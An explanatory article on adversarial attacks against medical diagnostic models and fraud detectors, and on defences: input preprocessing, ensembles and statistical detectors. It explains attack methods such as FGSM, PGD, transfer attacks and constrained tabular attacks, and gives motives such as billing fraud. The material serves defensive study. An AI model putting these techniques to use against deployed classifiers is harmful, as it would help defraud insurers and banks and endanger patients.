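# Input preprocessing, ensembles and statistical detection as defences for medical and financial AI

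## Adversarial inputs to diagnostic models and fraud detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images, where changes too faint to see can make a model mislabel, with high confidence, an image it had labelled correctly. Spammers were using the same approach before that research began, padding their messages with harmless words in the early 2000s to get past filters.

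Hospitals, insurers and banks now rely on models that are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A diagnostic model takes a scan or a photograph and returns a probability of disease. A fraud detector takes a card payment, an insurance claim or a loan application and returns a risk score. Payment or treatment depends on the output, and the person who supplies the input often has a stake in the result.

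### How a small change moves a large model

The usual explanation of adversarial inputs comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It starts with a model far simpler than a neural network, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change every value by up to ε can move each one in whichever direction raises the total. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A colour photograph 200 pixels on a side holds 120,000 values, so with ε = 0.02 and m = 0.01 the total rises by 24, enough to overturn nearly any decision. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the total by less than 0.1. This is why a model can classify a grainy scan correctly and still fail on one that looks clean.

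Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes with each input value. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. ε is the perturbation budget, which here limits how much any single value may change. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at an average confidence of 97.6%, so a model's confidence is a poor way to detect the attack.

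Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size, and after each step brings any value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been a standard test ever since.

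### What the attacker knows, and the 2018 demonstration

Computing that gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, can query the model repeatedly to search for a change that works, using either the scores it returns or only its final decisions. The attacker can also train a stand-in model (also called a "surrogate" or "substitute") on similar data, compute the attack on it, and submit the result to the target. This second method works because different models trained for the same job tend to make the same mistakes. Some attackers fall between these two categories, such as those who know the network's design but not its weights.

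Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, applied adversarial attacks to medical classifiers. They built three classifiers, modelled on the best-known successes of the time, to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, collapsed lung from chest X-rays, and melanoma from skin photographs. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fine-tuned on public medical data. They ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02, first on the models themselves and then on independently trained stand-ins with the same architecture.

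| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, black-box via stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each task had two possible answers, so 0% accuracy means that the model classified every sick patient as healthy and every healthy patient as sick, with an average confidence of 100%. The team also tested a visible patch, a small printed pattern that works on any image and that someone could in principle fix to a camera lens. White-box patches reduced accuracy to below 1% and black-box patches to below 10%. Pasting in a piece of a real diseased or healthy image left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%.

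These models had no defence, and a real attacker may not have a stand-in that shares the target's architecture. An attacker is more likely to have one in medicine than elsewhere, though, because most published diagnostic models of that period started from the same few public networks. Newer models are also vulnerable. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports a black-box attack on medical vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text, across six types of imaging. The altered scans led the models to wrong but clinically plausible diagnoses.

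### Why a transaction is not a scan

An attacker can change every pixel in a scan slightly and independently, and the result is still a scan. A financial record has far fewer values that an attacker can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests fraud and credit models on four public datasets with between 11 and 392 raw fields, many of which an attacker cannot alter.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, sort the restrictions into three kinds. Some fields the attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth or a credit bureau's file. Others accept only certain values: an age must be a whole number in a sensible range, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Finally, rules tie fields to one another. In the Lending Club loan data, the monthly instalment has to satisfy

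$$\text{instalment} = \frac{A \, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

where A is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attack that nudges the instalment to $300 and leaves everything else alone may well fool the model, but a one-line check would throw the record out before the model received it. A feasible attack is one that fools the model and still satisfies all the rules.

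The perturbation budget ε is also less meaningful for tabular data. A small change to a pixel leaves an image looking the same, but switching one field from "employed" to "unemployed" describes a different applicant, even though only one field has changed. In practice, a change matters if an investigator would notice it. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, therefore weighted each field by how likely a human reviewer was to check it, and directed their attacks towards the fields less likely to be checked.

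Many fraud detectors are ensembles of decision trees. XGBoost, a popular version, has no usable gradient, so gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD cannot run on it directly. Attackers have to search for adversarial inputs by querying the model, or craft them on a substitute model.

Records are still vulnerable. Cartella and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, then attacked the 82 risky test applications it had caught. They froze four fields an applicant could not alter and kept every other field to legal values, yet still got all 82 past the model. In one case, changing only the reported status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the rejection threshold of 0.192. They also used a stand-in model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, which they submitted to a fraud detector in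 live use. It accepted six automatically. The sample was small and they could not describe the detector, but the result does come from a deployed system.

Card fraud detectors are probably harder to attack than models that assess loan applications. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that card fraud models rely largely on features computed from a card's past transactions. A fraudster can choose the next payment but can't set those features directly, and there may be no payment that would produce the values an attack needs.

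Hospitals capture medical images in standard positions and exposures, so an attack need not survive changes in angle or lighting. Specialists also often disagree about the right answer, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases leaves little for a human reviewer to catch.

### Who would do this, and why

The most immediate motive for adversarial inputs in medicine is billing. Upcoding means submitting a code for a more expensive service than the one the doctor performed. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) gives the US government's example of a practice billing a follow-up visit as a comprehensive visit by a new patient. Insurers respond with automated fraud detectors, and doctors' offices learn by trial and error which combinations of codes get through. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a precursor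 of technical attacks. Some of it is not dishonest, because every code in the claim is true. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to refuse that pairing, and suggested billing for the component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure.

If an insurer required a melanoma model to confirm each mole from photographs before paying for its removal, a dishonest dermatologist would have a reason to alter them. Submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, and software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Adversarial noise avoids this problem because the image still matches the patient. The 2018 paper also describes how insurers could alter mildly positive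 retinal images to look healthier to a model and so avoid paying for surgery, and how drug companies could alter the scans that decide a trial. A doctor might even try to help a patient by wording a record so that a risk model approves a painkiller the patient needs.

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) wrote that image attacks were not very realistic at the time, because Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator using computer vision for approvals. Attacks involving insurance claims were closer to being realistic. Finlayson also thought it unlikely that anyone would tamper with a diagnosis to hurt a patient, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few had seemed motivated to try.

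The motive is clear in finance. Worldwide losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues. Cost limits card fraudsters, because each stolen card has a price and probing a detector uses up cards. Lunghi and colleagues note that the feedback is also unreliable, since a payment that goes through may still lead an investigator to block the card later. Loan applicants have fewer chances to experiment, but they supply much of the input themselves, including income, loan purpose and term.

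### How to keep score

The natural measure for a model under attack is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the remaining share, which the model misclassifies. Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that this rate isolates the attack's effect only if the attack started from inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

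A detector, which scores inputs for suspicion, needs different measures. The most common is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%. (For a diagnostic model, the same measure compares diseased and healthy cases.) The AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones that no hospital would tolerate. For example, a detector that ranks every attacked scan above 95% of clean scans and below the remaining 5%, which are unusual but genuine, has an AUC of 95%. Yet if the threshold is set so that fewer than 5% of clean scans raise an alarm, it catches no attacks. The detection rate at a set false-alarm rate is more informative. It is the share of attacked inputs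 that the detector catches when it may wrongly flag, say, 1% of clean ones.

Fraud is also rare. In one widely used set of 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. Researchers therefore look at precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of all fraud that the model flags. Moving the threshold can raise one while lowering the other. When Cartella and colleagues lowered the threshold of their loan model to 0.192, recall on their validation data rose from 38.1% to 95.2%, while precision fell from 66.6% to 42.6%. Accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 60.0%, even though the model caught far more bad loans. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. A random ranking scores roughly the share of fraud in the data, about 0.002 for the card transactions,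 so a PR-AUC of 0.6 there would be good, even though an AUC of 0.6 would be close to worthless.

### Where the defences sit

Three kinds of defence leave the trained model as it is. Input preprocessing changes the scan or record before it reaches the model, to remove or weaken whatever the attacker added. An ensemble replaces a single run with several models, or several runs of one model, and averages their outputs, takes a vote or treats disagreement as a warning. A statistical detector compares the input, the model's internal features or its output with what normal data produce, and sends anything unusual to a person or rejects it.

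Adversarial training, the usual yardstick for all of them, changes the model itself. The developer generates adversarial examples during training, attaches the correct labels and teaches the model to get them right. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to limit the damage. Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack was 46%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually causes some loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which in a clinic means more wrong diagnoses for patients whom nobody is attacking. These drawbacks make a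 filter that can be added to a finished model appealing.

But the attacker may know about a bolt-on filter. In a fixed attack, the attacker looks for a δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong, where f is the model, and ignores any defences before or after the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes those defences into account and looks for a δ that makes f(ψ(x + δ)) wrong, where ψ is the preprocessing step. If there is a detector as well, δ must also keep its suspicion score below the alarm threshold.

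Whether an attacker knows about the defence is a separate question from whether the attack is white-box or black-box. A study can accurately report an attack as white-box when the attacker knew every weight of the classifier but nothing about the filter. A high score against that attack is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the filter. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), a study of components that turn medical images into codes for other models to process, gives as its main concern the false confidence created by defences that look robust but collapse under an adaptive adversary.

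## How preprocessing, ensembles and statistical detectors work

A defence that doesn't change the model has to exploit some difference between what an attacker adds and what a normal scan or record contains. For example, rounding pixel values helps only if the attacker's change is small, and a vote among models helps only if the change doesn't fool most of them. Each method depends on an assumption like these, and an adaptive attacker looks for ways to violate it.

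### Rounding and compression

Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of values a pixel can take. A standard greyscale image uses 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 shades. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, scale each pixel x to lie between 0 and 1 and round it to i bits:

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

Rounding to 3 bits leaves only eight shades, about 36 levels apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This erases most small changes but magnifies the rest. Grey values 100 and 101 both become 109, so the one-level difference between them disappears. But 91 becomes 73 and 92 becomes 109, so the same difference grows to about 36 levels. Finlayson and colleagues used a budget of 0.02 on medical images, which lets an attacker change a pixel's value by up to five levels. That is enough to push 70 of the 256 shades across a rounding boundary.

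Bit-depth reduction suits images whose pixel values are far from any rounding boundary. Handwritten digits are nearly all black or white, and at 1 bit the only boundary is at 0.5, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. X-rays consist largely of middle greys, which smaller changes can push across the boundary. The method also assumes that fine differences in shade carry no diagnostic information, and it does not defend against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot.

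JPEG compression rounds patterns instead of pixels. It uses the discrete cosine transform, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes. The software cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which run from flat grey to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds each weight F to a multiple of a step size q:

$$F' = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/q)$$

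The step is generally larger for finer patterns, because people barely notice their loss, and lower quality settings make every step larger. If the step q is 40, a weight of 15 is rounded to 0 and its pattern disappears, while a weight of 25 is rounded to 40. The assumption is that most of the adversarial change is in fine patterns with small weights. Some of what a radiologist looks for, such as a hairline fracture, may be in those patterns too.

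### Smoothing and rebuilding an image

Smoothing adjusts each pixel using its neighbours. A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces the centre pixel with the middle value in the window. For example, a 3 × 3 window might hold 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103 around a centre pixel that an attacker has set to 255. Averaging the nine values would give 118, which is still visibly too bright, but the median is 101, in line with the surrounding pixels. The median filter is therefore well suited to attacks that change only a few pixels. It does not remove a small upward shift applied to every pixel in the window, because the median rises by the same amount.

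Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which the nearest pixels count most. Non-local means averages patches from a wider area that resemble the patch around the pixel. This averaging cancels noise whose mean is zero, which is true of most camera noise but not necessarily of a pattern someone has designed. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with others nearby and then denoises the result. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) applied it to chest X-rays in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

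All smoothing assumes that neighbouring pixels have largely similar values. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) argue in *MedRDF* that this holds for ordinary photographs, but that a lesion often occupies only a few pixels. A 3 × 3 median filter, for example, erases a bright spot of 2 × 2 pixels, because at most four of the nine pixels in any window are bright.

Total-variation denoising discards part of the image and rebuilds it in the simplest form that fits what is left. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, dropped each pixel with probability 0.5 and then solved for a new image z:

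$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, TV(z)$$

The mask M is 1 for the pixels they kept and 0 for the others, so the first term holds z close to the input only at the kept pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels, and λ (0.03 in their experiments) sets the weight of that sum. In a single row of greys, the values 100, 100, 140, 140 have a total variation of 40, while 100, 140, 100, 140 have 120, so the term penalises a ripple more than one clean edge. The method assumes that the attack consists of ripples and the anatomy of edges and smooth regions. This describes a lung's outline fairly well but the texture inside it poorly.

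In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also used image quilting, which replaces each 5 × 5 patch of an image with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. No pixel the attacker changed remains in the result, but the attacker still influences which patches the method picks. The method would also replace a rare lesion with something more common if the database had no close match.

A denoising autoencoder learns the cleaning step from data. It consists of an encoder, which squeezes the image into a much shorter code, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from the code. During training the network A receives a spoiled image and has to return the original:

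$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\, \| A_\phi(x + n) - x \|^2$$

Here φ stands for the autoencoder's parameters and n for the corruption in the image, either random noise or the output of an attack. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, put a convolutional autoencoder in front of pneumonia classifiers to clean chest X-rays altered by FGSM and PGD at five perturbation budgets. The autoencoder's short code is meant to retain ribs and lungs but not adversarial patterns. It also matters that n resembles later attacks. Because the decoder can only reproduce what it has learned, it may remove an unusual finding from the image.

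Diffusion purification goes furthest in rebuilding the image. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures one small step at a time. The defence runs it partway. It first drowns the input in random noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

where δ is the attacker's change, n is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. A network then estimates the noise in x_t, and the defence subtracts it step by step until a clean-looking image emerges. DiffPure, the best-known version, takes about 100 noising steps, against about 1,000 when the same kind of model generates a picture from nothing.

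At ᾱ = 0.9 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, and a change of 0.02 per pixel shrinks to 0.019. The noise in any one pixel is therefore about 17 times larger than the change, but an adversarial change adds up over many pixels. Across 120,000 values, the shifts of 0.019 combine into a displacement of about 6.6, while the noise in that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The noised attacked image therefore stays well apart from the noised clean one, and purification has to rely on the network to bring both back to the same picture.

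In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) identify DiffPure's weak point as its assumption that clean and attacked images look alike once noise is added, which is often false. More noise brings them closer but also destroys the image's broad structure. Their alternative trains the reverse steps to start from noised attacked images and end at the clean originals, so the developer has to generate attacks to train on.

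### Cleaning a record

Few of these methods carry over to financial data. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) points out that neighbouring transactions are less closely connected than words in a sentence, and that each one combines a merchant code with an amount. A median filter can't be applied to merchant codes, because they stand for categories, such as pharmacies and petrol stations, that have no meaningful order.

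Clipping works on one numerical field at a time. It pulls any value more than k standard deviations from the mean back to that limit:

$$v' = \min\big(\max(v,\ \mu - k\sigma),\ \mu + k\sigma\big)$$

If payments average $80 with a standard deviation of $60, clipping at k = 3 turns a $5,000 payment into one of $260. This limits how far an attacker can push a score with one extreme value, but it only helps if the attack depends on extreme values. Fraud detection also depends on some of them, since a $5,000 payment on a card normally used for groceries can be a sign of fraud.

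Binning sorts values into ranges and keeps only the range. It does for records what bit-depth reduction does for images, and it has the same flaw that a small change can move a value near a boundary into a different range. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) ran a contest between attackers and defenders of a model that predicts loan default from a customer's card and bank transactions. They sorted amounts into 100 bins with equal numbers of transactions in each, as routine preparation for a neural network and not as a defence. Binning probably adds little to a model made of decision trees, because a tree already uses only whether each field falls above or below certain cut-offs.

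A validity check rejects records that break a rule, such as a loan with the wrong instalment or a payment whose amount is implausible for the type of merchant. The contest's rules included such checks on the grounds that banks often have models that catch fake transactions. Attackers could change at most ten transactions per customer, and each amount had to stay within the range seen for that merchant category, narrowed by a factor of 0.95. A validity check catches every record that breaks its rules, whereas most defences catch attacks only with some probability, but it does nothing against an attack that stays within the rules.

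The team that won the defence half of the contest added a stronger filter. A separate model examined each transaction individually and deleted any it classified as probably altered by an attacker. The main models then scored the remaining history. This works only if the deletions affect an honest customer's score less than they affect the attack.

### Averaging and voting

The simplest ensemble runs several models on one input and averages their outputs. Rao and colleagues write the average as

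$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where l_k(x) holds the logits of model k, its raw scores for each class before it converts them into probabilities, and w_k is that model's weight. (They used the formula to attack several chest X-ray models at once, which works because an average of differentiable models has a gradient like any other.)

Averaging and voting can give different results. Suppose positive scores mean healthy, and three models give a scan +9, −2 and −2. The average is +1.7, so the scan is classified as healthy, although two of the three models classified it as diseased. Attacks often produce extreme scores, so voting is safer when an attack succeeds against only a minority of the models. If most of the models are wrong but their scores are close to zero, averaging is safer.

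Running one model many times is cheaper than training several. MedRDF does this for diagnostic models. It makes 10,000 copies of the scan, adds random noise to each, passes each through a simple denoiser such as a median filter, and asks the original model to label them all. The label with the most votes wins:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(h(D(x+\eta)) = k\big)$$

Here η is the noise, D the denoiser and h the diagnostic model. Xu, Zhang and Zhang base this on the idea that long training bends the model's decision boundary sharply and leaves small isolated pockets of wrong answers. In their account, an attacked scan lies in such a pocket, but most points around it lie outside and get the right label. The model must also be able to classify noisy scans, or a vote among them doesn't help.

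MedRDF then tests whether the leading label could be ahead by chance in the random draws. It takes the two most common labels, with counts n_A and n_B, and calculates the probability that a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times would give a split at least that uneven. If the probability is above 0.001, MedRDF abstains. With this many copies, a split of 4,700 to 4,300 passes easily, though that is only 47% of the copies against 43%. Passing means that further copies would very probably give the same winner, but that label may still be the wrong diagnosis.

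For the doctor, the method reports a second number, the Robust Metric:

$$RM = \frac{K\,(n_A - n_B)}{n}$$

K is the number of possible diagnoses and n is the number of copies. With three diagnoses, Xu, Zhang and Zhang suggest accepting a result only when RM exceeds 1, which ensures that the winning diagnosis has at least five ninths of the votes. The split of 4,700 to 4,300 gives an RM of 0.12, so the scan would get a second look.

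Other defences average predictions over random parts of the input. Guo and colleagues cut 30 random crops from an image, enlarged each to full size and averaged the predictions, assuming that an adversarial pattern loses its effect when it moves or changes scale. For transaction histories, the baseline defence of Zaytsev and colleagues scored a random 90% of a customer's transactions, repeated this nine times and averaged the scores. If an attacker has planted ten transactions, each sample keeps nine of them on average, and about one sample in three keeps all ten. If each planted transaction moved the score by a fixed amount, subsampling would leave roughly 90% of the attack's effect. Subsampling can weaken an attack further only if the attack depends on a precise combination or order of transactions.

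### Why the members must fail on different inputs

Suppose that three models each give a wrong answer on 10% of attacked scans, and that their mistakes are independent. In a two-way diagnosis the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

$$p_{maj} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three models each fail independently on 10% of attacked scans, the majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of them. An operator who treats any disagreement as an alarm misses only the 0.1% that fool all three. But if all three models fail on the same scans, the majority is wrong on 10% of attacked scans, the same as a single model, and the models never disagree on those scans. Voting can also increase errors. If each model fails independently on 60% of attacked scans, the majority is wrong on 65%.

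It is hard to make the models in an ensemble independent, because models tend to share their mistakes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that adversarial examples often carry over even between models with different training methods and entirely different training data. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, are probably far from independent.

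A better way to make the members differ is to give them different information. One entry by the contest's winning defenders took a weighted average of five tree-based models. Two of them used every feature and had a weight of 0.5 each. The other three had a weight of 1 each and used only features that an attacker could not change, so they made up three quarters of the total weight. However, these three models also have less information to use when nobody is attacking.

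### Detecting odd features inside the network

A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, known as features or activations, as it turns an image's pixels into a diagnosis. Many detectors test whether these features look normal instead of examining the image itself, because an attack is expected to make the features abnormal.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, work it out for a two-way diagnosis. Let z_i be a feature in the last layer before the output, and let w_i0 and w_i1 be its weights towards "healthy" and "diseased". An attacker who wants a healthy scan read as diseased lowers a loss J, whose gradient is

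$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

where p₁ is the model's current probability of disease. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes. Every step of the attack therefore tries to push the feature in the same direction, and the pushing doesn't stop when the diagnosis flips. After many steps the features can end up further out than those of any real diseased scan. With more than two diagnoses, the argument covers only those features that weigh more heavily towards the target diagnosis than towards any other.

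Kernel density estimation measures how crowded a scan's neighbourhood is. The detector takes the class c that the model has predicted and compares the scan's features f(x) with those of the training images in that class:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i \in X_c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at a distance of σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at 3σ contributes 0.0001, so only close neighbours count. A low total means that the scan resembles few training images with its predicted label. The method relies on the assumption that attacked inputs land far from real examples of the predicted class. The result depends heavily on σ, because every new scan looks isolated if σ is too small and none does if it is too large.

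The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual training images with a summary, the mean μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines the score at each layer of the network as

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, in units that account for how the features normally vary together. For example, if two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8, scans at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither feature is very unusual by itself. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for the first scan and 40 for the second, because the features usually rise and fall together. If clean features follow a bell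 curve, about 11% of clean scans are at least as far out as the first, and about two in a billion are at least as far out as the second.

In the full method, the detector also nudges the input towards its nearest class before scoring it. It then adds up the scores from all layers, using weights that a logistic regression has learned from normal and abnormal examples, as *Igeood* (2022) describes, so the developer needs some abnormal examples in advance. The method also assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud of the same shape. This may well not be true of a class such as "abnormal chest X-ray", which covers many unrelated conditions.

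Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) concerns the shape of the neighbourhood rather than its density. On a flat sheet of points, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore indicates in how many independent directions the data extend, and a detector can estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest normal examples:

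$$LID(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced the idea of detecting adversarial inputs by estimating the dimension of the data around them, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the ten nearest examples lie within a distance of 1 and the 320 nearest within a distance of 2, the dimension is about 5. The argument is that normal scans vary in relatively few ways, while an adversarial change pushes the features in directions that normal data never take, so from there the neighbours seem to spread out in many dimensions. The detector computes the estimate layer by layer, as Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) describe in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, and a small classifier combines the results.

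### Testing whether the answer is stable

Dropout uncertainty looks at the model's output instead. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. The detector leaves it on, runs the same scan T times, and measures how much the predicted probability p varies:

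$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^2$$

Four runs that give 0.96, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 have a variance of 0.00005, while runs that give 0.95, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.30 have a variance of 0.079. The higher variance suggests that the diagnosis depends on a few units. The method works only on networks that contain dropout layers, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes this as a serious limitation because newer designs often omit them.

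*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) combines dropout uncertainty with kernel density because the two should catch different attacks. An attacked input just outside the normal data tends to give unstable answers under dropout. One far from the normal data may get a very stable wrong answer, but its features have few neighbours. An attack would evade both measures if it moved the input among normal examples of the wrong class and the answer stayed stable there.

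Feature squeezing turns preprocessing into a detector. The operator runs the model g on the original image and again on a squeezed copy, for example one with a lower bit depth or a median filter, and adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$score(x) = \| g(x) - g(x_{squeezed}) \|_1$$

Suppose a scan gets 98% healthy and 2% diseased, and its squeezed copy gets 95% and 5%. The score is 0.06. If the squeezed copy gets 30% and 70% instead, the score is 1.36, out of a maximum of 2. A squeezer too crude to use on its own can still be useful here, because the diagnosis can come from the original scan. Some operators add random noise instead of squeezing. Both methods assume that disturbing a scan barely changes the model's answer if the scan is clean, but stops an adversarial change from working. If an attack survives the squeezing, both answers are wrong and the score is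 near zero.

Since different squeezers undo different attacks, Xu, Evans and Qi run several and keep the highest score. They acknowledge that this also selects the squeezer that does the most damage to a clean image. If three squeezers each raised false alarms on 5% of clean scans, independently of one another, at least one would raise a false alarm on 14% of them. The combined score therefore needs its own, higher threshold.

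### Comparing groups and training a discriminator

A two-sample test asks whether two collections of inputs come from the same source. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity function k, such as the bell-shaped one in the kernel density formula:

$$MMD^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

Here a and a′ are random members of a trusted collection, and b and b′ are random members of a suspect one. If the collections match, members of different collections resemble each other as much as members of the same collection do, and the result is zero. To judge whether a positive value could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles all the inputs into two random groups and checks how often those groups differ by at least as much.

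Xu, Evans and Qi dismiss such tests as impractical because they need large samples and cannot identify individual adversarial examples. That seems too harsh for insurance, where an auditor could reasonably compare a year of one clinic's scans with everyone else's. The greater difficulty is that unaltered scans dilute the difference the test measures. If the clinic alters one scan in 50, the MMD is a fiftieth of what it would be if every scan were altered, and distinguishing so small a value from zero takes a very large sample.

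A trained discriminator learns to tell attacked inputs from normal ones using examples instead of a theory of how they differ. Carlini and Wagner describe two designs. In one, the developer attacks the finished model, labels all the resulting images "adversarial", and retrains the model with that label as an extra class. In the other, the model is unchanged, and a second network learns to classify inputs as normal or attacked. A variant attaches the second network to a middle layer of the first, so that its input is features instead of pixels. The filter that deleted suspicious bank transactions was a discriminator of this type, trained on a selection of known attacks. All of these designs depend on future attacks resembling the ones used in training, and a discriminator can easily learn patterns specific to one attack program instead of anything common to attacks in general.

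### Setting the threshold and handling an alarm

Every detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. High scores are suspicious, except with kernel density and the Mahalanobis score, where low ones are. The threshold is usually set without attacked examples. Xu, Evans and Qi score a set of clean images and choose a threshold that no more than 5% of them exceed. With 2,000 clean scans, at most 100 may score above it. This sets the false-alarm rate in advance, while the detection rate depends on the attack.

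Setting the threshold on a clean set fixes the false-alarm rate only for inputs like those in that set. If a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank opens in another country, legitimate inputs may start to score as abnormal, and the hospital or bank would have to reset the threshold. Even if the rate holds steady at 5%, a department that reads 1,000 scans a day would have to deal with about 50 false alarms daily without any attack.

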